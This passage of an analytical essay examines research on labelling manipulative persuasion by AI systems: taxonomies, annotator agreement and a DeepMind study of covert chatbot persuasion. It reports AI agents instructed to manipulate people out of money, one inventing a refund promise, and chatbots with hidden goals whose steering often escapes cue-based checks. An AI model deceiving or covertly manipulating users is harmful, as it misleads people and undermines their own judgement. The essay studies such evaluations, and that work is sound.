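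Kong explained the reasoning in an earlier plan for the research. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Kong assumes that manipulation works on the fast kind and rational persuasion on the slow kind, and argues that persuasion aimed at fast thinking is the risky sort.

But a technique doesn't determine how carefully someone thinks. A reader can accept a statistic at a glance because numbers look scientific, and a frightening description of a symptom can make someone think hard about seeing a doctor. The reasoning also leaves out El-Sayed's condition that manipulation must degrade the person's decision-making. Without that condition, every appeal to an authority counts as manipulation, including ones that help people decide well.

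Because personal disclosure includes opinions, the taxonomy counts "I think this drug works" as rational persuasion and "Most cardiologists would advise this drug" as manipulation, even though most patients would be wiser to listen to the cardiologists. The taxonomy also excludes misinformation as beyond its scope. El-Sayed's definition includes misrepresenting information as one of the main routes to manipulation, but an invented statistic fits most naturally under "empirical evidence" in the ten-technique list.

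### How two researchers labelled 1,887 comments

The comments come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change the mind of whoever started the discussion. Kong and colleagues kept comments of 70 to 200 characters with at least five upvotes and removed any that were toxic or profane, which left 18,160. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, then discarded comments that did not look persuasive and sorted the rest. The researchers took 900 that the models had labeled rational and 1,100 that they had labeled manipulative.

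Two of the paper's authors first labelled six rounds of 50 comments, and after each round they discussed their disagreements for one to three hours. In the last two rounds they agreed on whether a comment was rational or manipulative 85 to 89 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was between 0.69 and 0.71, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them, so only one person labelled each. After dropping about 110 comments that were unclear or not persuasive, they had 1,165 examples of rational persuasion and 722 of manipulation.

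This is fairly good agreement for a hard task, and much better than that of the annotators who used the 23-technique list. But these two colleagues learned to label alike through many hours of discussion, so the result doesn't show that strangers would agree from the written definitions alone. Agreement was also measured on only 100 comments. If the two would have disagreed at the same rate on the rest, and each comment has one right answer, then at least 5.5 to 7.5 percent of the single labels are wrong, or roughly 95 to 130 of the 1,700.

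The models and the researchers differed on which comments were manipulative. The models put 1,100 comments on the manipulative side, but the researchers found only 722 manipulative comments in the whole collection. Even if every discarded comment came from those 1,100, the researchers must have judged at least 265 of them rational.

Negative emotional appeal (418 comments) and othering (163) account for 80 percent of the manipulative comments. The rest include 33 cases of social conformity, 18 of scarcity, seven of authority appeal and three of status quo bias. Seven appeals to authority in nearly 1,900 comments seems very few for a debating forum. The models may have filtered some out. The taxonomy may also have lowered the count, because it has no category for rational appeals to authority. An annotator who thought a comment used an expert's opinion well would have had to label it as something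 else, such as evidence. The dataset therefore can't show how often appeals to authority are manipulative.

Kong and colleagues then asked three language models to tell the rational comments from the manipulative ones. GPT-4.1 did best, at about 75 percent accuracy when the prompt included a few labelled examples. Calling every comment rational would have scored 62 percent, more than the 58 percent Llama 3.2 3B scored without examples. In GPT-4.1's best run, about a third of the comments it flagged as manipulative were ones the researchers had labelled rational, and it missed 28 percent of those they had labelled manipulative. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step did not help.

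These models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But a high score would show that a model had learned to label comments as these two researchers did, which would demonstrate skill at detecting manipulation only if their labels were right.

### The published examples

Kong and colleagues print one example of each technique. Their example of negative emotional appeal is convincing. A commenter tells an opponent that they lack empathy and should see a psychologist, or few people will want to associate with them. The comment shames the opponent without addressing anything they said.

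The example of othering is much less convincing. The commenter writes that certain people, presumably prisoners, come out to "no job, no home" and are then more dangerous than before, to themselves and to everyone else. The paper defines othering as attributing bad characteristics to an out-group and good ones to an in-group. The commenter praises no in-group, and seems to blame the former prisoners' behaviour on their circumstances rather than their character. The commenter could easily have been arguing for shorter sentences or more help after release. The comment is also a causal claim that a criminologist could test, so "logical appeal" would fit at least as well, and that label would move the comment to the rational side. Anyone who used the example as a guide might flag a charity's leaflet about homelessness among former prisoners.

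The example of authority appeal may be mislabelled. The commenter quotes Alfred Nobel's prediction that dynamite would bring peace sooner than "a thousand world conventions", and adds "Need I say more?" Nobel died in 1896, 18 years before the First World War. If the commenter was replying to someone who thought that terrible weapons prevent wars, the quotation was probably a sarcastic reminder that Nobel had been wrong, which would make it a counterexample, a legitimate form of argument. A reader would need the original post to be sure. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that labelling comments one at a time loses the context of the conversation.

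In the example of status quo bias, a commenter writes that taxing guns "is now, and will always be, perfectly constitutional" and tells the reader to ask a lawyer. The commenter is overconfident, but is making a claim about the law and suggesting how to check it. The claim doesn't rely on a preference for leaving things as they are. In the example of social conformity, a commenter writes that most young women in Germany shave and that those who don't are often ridiculed. This could be an attempt to apply pressure or an honest answer to a question about what people do. The commenter also admits to knowing only about Germany.

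The labels for rational persuasion have problems too. The example for "empirical evidence" is a comment arguing that Rohypnol should stay illegal because, as far as the commenter knows, it has no realistic medical or recreational use. The comment contains no data, and its main factual claim is wrong, since doctors in several countries prescribe the drug for insomnia. The commenter was probably mistaken, but if someone who knew the truth wrote the same words, they would be lying, and the comment would still get a label that marks safe persuasion.

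Ten examples are too few to estimate how many of the 1,887 labels are wrong. But researchers normally choose examples to make a category clear, so the doubtful ones here suggest that the categories are unclear.

### Are scarcity appeals manipulative?

"Only two rooms left at this price" is an appeal to scarcity, which Kong and colleagues classed as manipulation in their taxonomy. Four months later, another study classed the same technique as ethical.

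In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become harder to persuade once they understand how language models work. About half of the 274 US participants played through a tutorial in the role of a model in training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked with an AI agent that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a certain hotel. The money was imaginary. The agents succeeded with 48 percent of those who had done the tutorial and 59 percent of the others.

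The researchers also had a language model label every sentence the agents wrote. The categories came from a list of 40 techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled in 2024 to test whether persuasion could get language models to break their safety rules. The agents wrote 3,610 sentences in MakeMePay, the scenario about handing over money. Under these labels, 51 percent of the sentences used "ethical" strategies, 1.1 percent used "unethical" ones, and the remaining 48 percent were greetings and other talk with no strategy.

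The agent seems reasonably honest from those figures, even though its instructions were to "manipulate them into giving some or all of that money" as soon as possible. The instructions also said that it would never meet the person again, so it should do anything in its power to get the money. OpenAI originally designed the task to measure manipulation.

The unethical share is low because only two categories counted towards it: deception, with 35 sentences, and social sabotage, with five. The ethical total included 230 appeals to scarcity, 181 emotional appeals, and 339 sentences labelled "information bias", which covers techniques such as framing and anchoring. Classifying the same sentences differently changes the result. Counting scarcity as unethical, as Kong's group would, raises the unethical share from 1.1 to 7.5 percent, and also counting information bias, on the ground that it exploits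 cognitive biases, raises it to 17 percent.

The two groups seem to mean roughly the same thing by scarcity, and Kong and colleagues cite Zeng's list as one of the sources for their definition. They disagree about which heading the technique belongs under.

Counting sentences is also a poor way to measure deception. Forty unethical sentences among 76 participants is about one for every two conversations, and one lie can be enough to deceive someone. One participant who paid explained that the AI had said the money could be refunded if things didn't work out, but there is nothing about refunds in the agent's instructions. The labelling was also not accurate enough for such a small category. A researcher checked 210 sentences and found that 88 percent of the labels were right. At that rate, about 430 of the 3,610 labels would be wrong, more than ten times the number of sentences labelled unethical.

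An agent told to manipulate people can still write many innocent sentences, such as "Hello, how are you today?", so labeling them innocent isn't necessarily a mistake. But counting such sentences gives little reassurance, because they can be part of the manipulation. Gorin's schemer, for example, gives sound advice for two months to prepare for a lie. The participants did notice some difference between the agents, giving the MakeMePay agent an average of 4.9 and the charity agent 5.6 on a seven-point questionnaire about ethical persuasion.

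The hotel scenario shows why neither verdict on scarcity can be right every time. Fan and colleagues gave some of the promoted hotels very few free rooms to prompt the agent to appeal to scarcity. In the part of the hotel list they print, promoted hotels had one to three rooms left and most others had about ten. They also instructed the agent to encourage people to exceed their budget for a promoted hotel. Fifteen percent of the agent's sentences appealed to scarcity, and none of its sentences was labeled unethical.

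Whether an appeal to scarcity is manipulative depends largely on whether the shortage is real and matters to the person, and neither taxonomy requires annotators to check. Within the simulation, a warning that a hotel had two rooms left was true, but it would be a lie on a real booking site that invented low numbers for the hotels that paid it. A traveller who needs to be in New York on Friday would be glad to hear that a suitable hotel really is about to fill up.

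### How the public sorts the techniques

The survey by Muir and colleagues at Bath Spa University lets readers compare researchers' verdicts with other people's. Participants rated 40 of the 42 techniques, because people in a pilot study had not understood the other two. Participants imagined someone trying to get them to do something for that person's benefit, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer, and then rated each technique on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion.

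A statistical analysis of the ratings, which also included harm and covertness, found two clusters rather than three, so people did not treat manipulation as a category of its own. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to a "persuasion" cluster and 12 to a "manipulative-coercive" one, while 10 were split too evenly to assign. Reminding someone of scarcity averaged 3.3 on the scale and fell in the persuasion cluster, but almost a third of its individual ratings fell in the manipulative-coercive one.

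| Technique | Kong and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | UK public, in Muir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and evidence | Rational persuasion | Ethical | Persuasion |
| Scarcity | Manipulation | Ethical | Persuasion |
| Authority | Manipulation | Ethical | Persuasion if speakers cite their own credentials; manipulative-coercive if they refer to a superior |
| What other people do or think | Manipulation | Ethical | Divided on social norms and group opinions; manipulative-coercive for peer pressure |
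| Negative emotion | Manipulation | Ethical, with other emotional appeals | Manipulative-coercive for guilt and anger; divided on emotional pleas |

All three agree about reasons and evidence but about little else, and this is the strategy that looks most respectable when a chatbot uses it to mislead someone. The public also drew distinctions that the researchers' categories are too broad to capture. For example, people distinguished mentioning what others do from applying peer pressure, while Kong's "social conformity" covers both.

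Public opinion can't settle what manipulation is. Most people might be wrong about scarcity or might never have thought about how booking sites use it. The ratings also varied with the rater. Participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about resisting other people's influence rated the techniques as slightly more harmful and more covert than those who scored lowest did. A project that recruited suspicious annotators could therefore label more of its data as manipulation.

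Muir and colleagues gave participants very little context because they wanted reactions to the techniques themselves. They expect that in real conversations people's judgements would also depend on the speaker's motives, the relationship and who holds power over whom. Taxonomies that attach a fixed verdict to each technique leave out these factors.

### The case for a working taxonomy

Taxonomy researchers have a reasonable reply to these criticisms. Kong and colleagues point out that earlier public datasets treated all persuasion alike, so nobody could use them to measure whether a model distinguishes manipulation from rational argument. A developer who trained a chatbot on such data might even teach it manipulative habits by accident. A rough taxonomy at least gives people something to test and correct. The conflict over scarcity could be found only because both groups had written down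 their categories and published their counts.

There is also a principled reason for judging techniques instead of results. The taxonomies follow El-Sayed and colleagues in focusing on process harm, meaning damage to a person's ability to think for themselves. This can occur even if the person ends up making a good choice, as when Faden's doctor gets a patient to take the right drug by threatening to be upset. A method that only looked for bad results would miss this harm.

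A list of techniques can be useful even if it can't reliably separate manipulation from legitimate argument. El-Sayed's group describe their set of mechanisms as only a starting point. Piskorski and colleagues suggest using their classifier to flag paragraphs for a human analyst. If it flagged King's speech, the analyst would dismiss the flag within seconds. Specific labels could also help readers more than a general warning. Kong and colleagues imagine tools that identify techniques in real time and respond differently to each. For an appeal to scarcity, such a tool might suggest checking whether the room is available elsewhere.

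This is a good defence of naming techniques, but it doesn't justify attaching a verdict to each name. The tool that prompts a traveller to check for other rooms would be just as useful if it labelled scarcity a technique and left open whether this instance was manipulative. The verdict becomes harmful when software acts on it without a human analyst, for example by blocking every appeal to authority in a chatbot's medical advice.

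Labeling the technique separately from judging whether a message is manipulative would also make the data more informative. Annotators could record that a message appeals to scarcity, and someone with access to the booking records could then record whether the shortage was real. If 60 out of 100 such messages were accurate and helpful, researchers would learn that the technique is a weak sign of manipulation. Annotators using Kong's taxonomy would record all 100 as manipulation, because it defines the technique as manipulative.

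## Whether trained annotators agree

Recording the technique separately from the verdict will help only if annotators can agree on the technique. Researchers have measured this agreement for most large collections of labelled text. Trained annotators working alone have often agreed surprisingly little, but they have agreed more after discussing their labels or seeing a computer's suggestions.

### Agreement beyond chance

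Suppose two annotators read the same 100 chatbot replies, and each flags 20 as appeals to fear. Both annotators flag 10 of the same replies. They therefore agree on 80 replies, the 10 that both flagged and the 70 that neither did.

Two annotators can agree on most replies by chance. If each flags 20 of 100 replies at random, the chance that both flag a given reply is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, and the chance that neither does is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. They would therefore agree on 68 percent of the replies on average.

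Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators improved on chance, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The low score reflects a real problem, because when one annotator flags a reply, the other flags it only half the time.

A similar gap appears in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion among AI agents. People checked whether a model had correctly labelled persuasion techniques in the agents' conversations. When two people checked the same 208 labels, they agreed on 75 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.19. Working back from the formula for kappa, chance alone would have produced about 69 percent agreement. When nearly all the answers are the same, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so it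 is best read alongside the raw percentage.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, comparing the amount observed with the amount expected by chance. It can handle more than two annotators, texts that some of them skipped, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value.

Agreement is harder to reach, and to measure, when annotators have to find techniques in an article as well as name them. One example of loaded language in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* is "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting". One annotator might mark "childish", another might mark "childish shouting", and a third might miss the phrase. A measure called gamma accounts for this. It pairs overlapping passages, scores how well their positions and labels match, and corrects for chance. Gamma is strict, so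 a gamma of 0.5 does not mean the same as a kappa of 0.5.

### Two large campaigns

For that 2019 collection, the researchers first considered paying members of the public to label articles. In early trials, people rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs, so the researchers hired professional annotators instead. The annotators worked in two pairs and looked for eighteen techniques in 451 articles.

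Before discussing their work, the pairs reached gamma agreement scores of only 0.24 and 0.28. When the researchers ignored the labels and compared only which passages each person had marked, the scores rose only to 0.30 and 0.34. The annotators therefore disagreed mainly about whether to mark a passage at all, rather than what to call it.

Each pair then met with a more senior colleague to settle the final labels. The teams kept 53 percent of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator in a pair had spotted. So in roughly half of these cases the other annotator had apparently missed something, and in the rest the team decided there was nothing to mark.

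After these meetings, the gamma between each annotator's original labels and the final ones ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. But the annotators had helped choose the final labels, so this partly compares people with themselves. The same problem affects the average of about 0.6 in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* and the gammas in *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), which were 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English with the list of 23 techniques.

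*Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) analyses the six-language annotation campaign that introduced those 23 techniques. Most of the roughly 40 annotators were media analysts or language researchers, and about 80 percent had done similar work. They read 60 pages of guidelines, answered practice questions and labelled trial articles. At least two people then labelled each article independently, and the organisers sent them weekly reports of possible disagreements.

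Despite this preparation, alpha was 0.342, about half the recommended minimum. It was 0.415 among the stronger annotators and 0.250 among the weaker ones.

Stefanovitch and Piskorski note that these figures describe the labels before curation. During curation, experienced annotators discussed each article with the people who had labelled it and resolved the conflicts. Stefanovitch and Piskorski estimated how consistent the final labels were from two curators who had earlier labelled the same articles independently. The curators' alpha was 0.588, which is much higher than the earlier figures but still below 0.667. Piskorski and colleagues explain that it comes from a single pair working in Italian.

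Stefanovitch and Piskorski also used software to find passages with similar meanings in different articles and languages. Annotators had labelled equivalents of an Italian word for "fascists" as loaded language in German, name calling in Polish and repetition in Russian. Even after curation, matched passages had the same label only 57 percent of the time. The figure fell to 35 percent when the researchers excluded loaded language and name calling, the two most common labels.

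The matching was crude, so these percentages probably understate how consistent the labels were. Of the 502 apparent conflicts the researchers checked, 237 involved passages with unrelated meanings, but 123 involved passages that meant essentially the same thing.

### Easy and hard labels

Annotators disagreed far more about some labels than others. Stefanovitch and Piskorski calculated how often two annotators disagreed about each label when they had marked almost the same passage. The table gives some of the results, where 0 means they never disagreed and 1 means they always did.

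| Label | Kind | All annotators | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Descriptive | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Descriptive | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Straw man | Evaluative | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Appeal to authority | Descriptive | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Appeal to time | Descriptive | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Causal oversimplification | Evaluative | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| False dilemma | Evaluative | 0.40 | 0.15 |
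| Casting doubt | Descriptive | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Repetition | Descriptive | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Red herring | Evaluative | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Whataboutism | Evaluative | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Annotators disagree less, on average, about descriptive labels. The five "justification" labels, which include appeals to authority, popularity and fear, have an average disagreement of 0.20. The average is 0.37 for the six "simplification" and "distraction" labels, which are all defined as faults in an argument.

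Evaluative labels often require more of annotators. In their later work on Slavic languages, Piskorski and colleagues explain that annotators can spot a straw man only if they remember what the opponent said earlier. To spot a red herring, they must notice that the topic has changed without good reason, which is difficult in a complicated debate because the new topic may seem relevant.

This pattern has several exceptions. Annotators agreed slightly more about straw men than about appeals to authority. Two descriptive labels, casting doubt and repetition, had some of the lowest agreement. Casting doubt is easy to confuse with questioning someone's reputation and often forms part of another technique. Agreement on repetition was low because its definition covered two very different things. So even a label that makes no judgement about the argument can be hard to apply if it is badly defined.

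Some of these figures probably rest on very few passages. Among the weaker half of the annotators, nine of the 23 labels have a disagreement rate of exactly 1.00, which one or two passages could produce. Straw men were also rare in the 2019 collection, with only 15 in 451 articles.

The ranking also changes from one project to another. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts looked for 20 fallacies in Italian social media posts. Doubt had one of the best agreement scores (0.71), while loaded language scored 0.44.

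Cherry picking had the lowest agreement, at 0.34. One of their examples is a post arguing that there is no global warming because the river Dora is full of water. To recognise this as cherry picking, an annotator has to know what evidence the writer ignored. Of the 20 fallacies, cherry picking is also the closest to what the paid chatbot does when it recommends a heart drug and leaves out the data showing that the user would not benefit.

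Annotators can agree much more when the list of labels is short and the setting is narrow. According to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), human annotators exceeded an alpha of 0.70 when they applied ten persuasion strategies to conversations about donating to charity. Nobody has measured human agreement on the 41 labels the same paper uses. Kong and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of about 0.7 when choosing only between rational persuasion and manipulation, after long discussions with each other.

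### What the ban on outside knowledge buys

The guidelines for the six-language campaign required annotators to leave a passage unmarked if they were unsure about it, and banned outside knowledge and fact-checking. Ramponi and colleagues likewise told their annotators to ignore whether a statement was true.

The ban makes sense because checking whether a statement is true does not settle which label it should get. Annotators also know different things, and someone with strong political opinions may be convinced that everything the other side claims is false.

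The guidelines listed patterns to look for so that annotators could apply the simplification labels without outside knowledge. One pattern for a false dilemma is an argument that there are only two options, the first is unacceptable, and so the second must be right. This may be why the stronger annotators disagreed about false dilemmas only 15 percent of the time.

Suppose that 100 passages fit this pattern and that a third option exists in 40 of them. Two annotators who follow the rule strictly will mark all 100 and agree every time, but 60 of their labels will be wrong. Now suppose they use their own knowledge instead, each labels 80 percent of the passages correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 68 passages, with a kappa of 0.35, but each will make only 20 mistakes. In this example, the ban makes annotators agree more often but makes their labels less accurate.

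Many annotators did not keep to the ban. Stefanovitch and Piskorski report that media analysts often relied on background knowledge, especially for simplification and distraction, and that some linked their labels to whether a claim was true. The researchers reasonably count this as a mistake, since the aim was to label techniques consistently. But an analyst who knows that a politician has concealed a third option has the most useful evidence available for detecting manipulation. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because analysts were judging whether the text was manipulative, a more important question than the one in the guidelines.

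The ban therefore excludes many of the facts that determine whether an argument is manipulative, and the annotators still did not agree well. Agreement might have been even lower if the ban had been lifted, but nobody ran the campaign without it.

Another solution is to give all the annotators the same facts. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a study of how chatbots promote books. Their coding instructions included each book's catalogue entry, with its average rating, and stated whether the book was sponsored. If a chatbot claimed a book had "mixed reviews" when its rating was 4.6, a coder could see that the claim was false. Human coders reached kappas of 0.85 to 1.0 on a sample of 75 items.

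This task was easier than labelling the news because the coders had a catalogue containing nearly everything they needed. News articles and most chatbot conversations do not come with one. The sample was also small. Still, the result suggests that annotators can take facts into account and agree, as long as they all have the same facts.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Annotators who agree may still be wrong. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, studied a project in which annotators looked for 22 techniques in memes. Two people labelled each meme and then settled on joint labels with a consolidator. Each week, an expert in argumentation and persuasion reviewed and relabelled about 100 of the memes that had been through this process.

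Agreement between annotators was a poor guide to whether their labels matched the expert's. In weeks when the annotators agreed more with each other, their labels were not reliably closer to the expert's. This may be because annotators can share a misunderstanding. If two annotators both think that every rude word is name calling, they will agree every time and make the same mistakes.

The evidence is limited because a comparison over 13 weeks could easily miss a moderate relationship, and because a single expert judged which labels were correct. Discussion seemed to help, though. Individual annotators had kappas of 0.13 to 0.38 with the expert, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for their joint labels. But the expert was reviewing the joint labels and may have been influenced by them.

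Most of the errors were omissions. The expert found that the annotators had missed 1,102 techniques, added 706 labels that did not belong and given 193 passages the wrong label. Weekly feedback quickly reduced the number of incorrect labels but had much less effect on omissions.

The annotators kept missing loaded language and name calling throughout the project. These labels were among those with the least disagreement in the six-language campaign, but disagreement was measured only on passages that both annotators had marked. An annotator who overlooked half of the loaded language in an article could still have had a perfect agreement score.

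*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports even lower agreement in tweets about the war in Ukraine. Three annotators chose the most important of 14 techniques in each of 355 tweets. All three agreed on only 7.6 percent of the tweets, and alpha was 0.12. Many tweets contained several techniques, so annotators who saw the same ones could still disagree about which mattered most. But alpha was only 0.21 even when they chose between three broad categories.

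The researchers then gave annotators help from a language model, which picked out suspicious passages and suggested a label for each. All three annotators now chose the same technique for 48 percent of the tweets, and alpha rose to 0.59. The average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41.

The model may have helped by pointing out passages that the annotators would have missed, but they may also have been copying it. The model also chose an overall label for each tweet, which the researchers hid from the annotators. The kappa between this hidden label and the annotators' majority choice was still 0.84. The annotators could often have guessed the hidden label, because in tweets with at least three marked passages, the first passage's label matched it 77 percent of the time.

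Sahitaj and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on a model's suggestions. Three annotators who always accepted the suggestions would agree perfectly, even if the suggestions were bad. Researchers could test for this by including deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many the annotators accept. Sahitaj and colleagues had also replaced one of the annotators and selected the tweets differently, so the suggestions may not explain the whole improvement.

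### Labelling intentions

Many accounts of manipulation depend on what the speaker is trying to do, so annotators could label aims instead of techniques. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to tweets from the same collection. It reorganises propaganda into 17 labels under broad aims such as shifting blame, building loyalty to a group and confusing the audience.

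Annotators agreed less on the new labels (kappa = 0.31) than on the older technique labels that Sahitaj and colleagues had used (kappa = 0.59). For one tweet, annotators cast three votes for discrediting an opponent, two for shifting blame and two for distorting reality. Stähelin and colleagues think such disagreements arose because several aims were plausible at once, not because the guidelines were unclear. They also think researchers have to choose between realistic labels and reliable ones.

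That conclusion may be too pessimistic about labelling aims. The older labels' score of 0.594 matches the one Sahitaj and colleagues obtained when annotators could see a model's suggestions. Without suggestions, alpha was 0.12. People working unaided may therefore have agreed more about aims than about techniques. But this comparison isn't fair either, because the team developed the new labels from its own annotators' descriptions of tweets, which probably gave those annotators an advantage.

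*IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about influence among teenagers, compares how well annotators agree on several questions about the same texts. Annotators made about 4,600 judgements on each of the last four questions in the table and slightly more on the first. They could also answer that a case was hard to assess. Most of the kappas give partial credit when answers are close but not identical.

| What annotators judged | Kappa | Times they found it hard to assess |
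|---|---|---|
| Whether influence was present | 0.41 | 69 |
| How clear the intention was | 0.30 | 41 |
| How severe the consequences would be | 0.14 | 115 |
| How much the target resisted | 0.68 | 1,393 |
| Whether the target complied | 0.91 | 2,032 |

Annotators agreed well about what the target did, but poorly about what the speaker intended and how much harm would follow. Most philosophers use intentions and effects to distinguish manipulation from innocent influence.

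The annotators said compliance was hard to assess in 44 percent of cases, and the high kappa covers only the cases they felt able to judge. They hardly ever said the same about intention, even though they often disagreed about it. Their agreement on intention might have been higher if they had skipped the cases they were least sure about.

The annotators did not agree much about techniques either. When two of them labelled the same text, an average of about 36 percent of the techniques that either one named were named by both. For example, if one chose flattery and guilt and the other chose guilt and threats, the overlap would be 33 percent.

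### Misread rules or different judgements?

Stefanovitch and Piskorski think most of the disagreement in the six-language campaign came from annotators not following the definitions. Some took the word "simplification" literally and marked anything that seemed too simple, instead of looking for the patterns described in the guidelines. Others thought an appeal to authority had to involve someone they considered an authority. Some did not realise that arguing against an idea because it is unpopular counts as an appeal to popularity.

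Better training could correct mistakes like these. The large gap between stronger and weaker annotators on false dilemmas supports this, as does the effect of the expert's feedback on incorrect labels in the meme project.

Misread rules cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two Italian curators knew the guidelines well, and their alpha was still only 0.588. For appeal to time, red herring and several other labels, the stronger annotators disagreed with one another more often than the whole group did. Stefanovitch and Piskorski also acknowledge that cultural differences affected which words people considered loaded. And if trained analysts keep misreading a rule, the rule itself may be part of the problem.

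Ramponi and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real differences of judgement. Their two experts labelled 1,440 posts over five rounds. After each round, they discussed every disagreement and corrected any labels that came from an error or a lapse of attention. If both interpretations were plausible, they kept both.

The work took about 380 hours, and the experts finished with gamma agreement scores of 0.62 for finding fallacies and 0.54 for labelling them. Discussion improved agreement in every round, but the scores after discussion stayed in about the same range. In the last round, the experts were less willing to change their minds. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that the experts had come to understand the fallacies better, though they may also have become attached to their own interpretations. With only two experts, we can't tell how many other people would share either one's view.

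Other researchers have looked for groups of annotators with similar perspectives. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators decided whether online comments told a story, with an overall kappa of 0.40. Sorting the annotators into two groups by how well they agreed with one another raised kappa to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. *ARGUS* interprets this as evidence of stable differences in perspective. But grouping people who agree will raise agreement within each group even if their differences are partly random. The evidence would be more convincing if the same groups also agreed on new comments.

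*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) also reports that agreement on enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, depended mainly on who was annotating. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches of text. This fits both explanations, because a low-scoring pair could include a careless reader or be two careful readers who understand arguments differently.

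One way to tell carelessness from a real difference in interpretation is to give annotators the same texts again some months later. Careless annotators will often contradict their earlier labels, while those with a settled interpretation will mostly repeat them. The comparison of similar passages in the six-language campaign gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. After curation, a single curator had given matching passages the same label about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two different curators. Curators were therefore inconsistent with their own labels as well as with each other's, though different curators often worked in different languages and the software matched many passages wrongly.

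Both explanations probably account for part of the disagreement. More training makes sense when annotators have misunderstood a rule, but if two careful experts have good reasons for different labels, training them to agree would only hide the disagreement.

Ramponi and colleagues therefore keep both experts' labels and test classifiers against each set. This works for research, but a company that blocks manipulative replies has to decide what to do when its annotators disagree. It could block only the replies that both annotators flag. In the example of the 100 chatbot replies, it would then block 10 of the 30 replies that at least one annotator flagged as appealing to fear.

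## Whether labelled techniques predict changed minds

Even if annotators agreed perfectly on which replies appeal to guilt, the label might not predict how those replies affect people. Researchers can test this by having people talk to a chatbot, labelling its replies and checking whether the labelled techniques are associated with changed beliefs. If they were, a developer could test a model before release by counting techniques, without recruiting thousands of people each time. So far the link looks weak, though what follows from that is less clear.

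### Eight cues and 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut, Rasmi Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. Some considered a public policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition. Others chose between two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements.

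The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, people read cards that argued for one side.
- In the covert-goal condition, people talked to a model that was secretly trying to move them to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive them.
- In the cue condition, the model also had a covert goal, and its instructions told it to use manipulative cues.

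A manipulative cue is a type of statement that an evaluation counts as a sign of manipulation. After consulting outside experts, the researchers chose eight from the list by El-Sayed's group:

- false promises, which tempt someone with a reward that the speaker cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to come
- false urgency or scarcity, which presses someone to act by stressing a time limit or a shortage
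- appeals to guilt, which make someone feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by failing to act
- appeals to fear, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones
- doubt in one's environment, which raises questions about information from other people or from institutions such as the media
- doubt in one's perception, which questions someone's views, abilities or memory
- othering and maligning, which gives an out-group bad characteristics or blames someone unfairly
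- social conformity pressure, which pushes someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society.

The list mixes descriptive and evaluative labels. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, but an appeal to guilt counts even if the guilt is deserved. "False urgency" sounds evaluative, but its definition also covers real deadlines.

Another language model marked the cues in each reply. The researchers used it only on the policy conversations because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the model writing them had instructions to use cues, and in 8.8 percent when that model had only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

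How often cues appear does vary with a model's instructions. In simulated conversations, with a second model playing the participant, the judge found cues in 64.5 percent of replies in the cue condition, 22.3 percent in the covert-goal condition, and 1.9 percent when the model's only task was to help the person decide.

But when the model had only a covert goal, most of its replies to real people contained no cue. If each reply independently had an 8.8 percent chance of containing one, about 63 percent of five-reply conversations would contain none. An inspector who checked such a conversation for the eight cues would not detect that the model was taking sides.

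### More cues, similar effects

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved at least halfway from their first rating towards the extreme they already favoured. They counted it as flipped if their rating crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards supported. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues | Did the two chatbot conditions differ significantly? |
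|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
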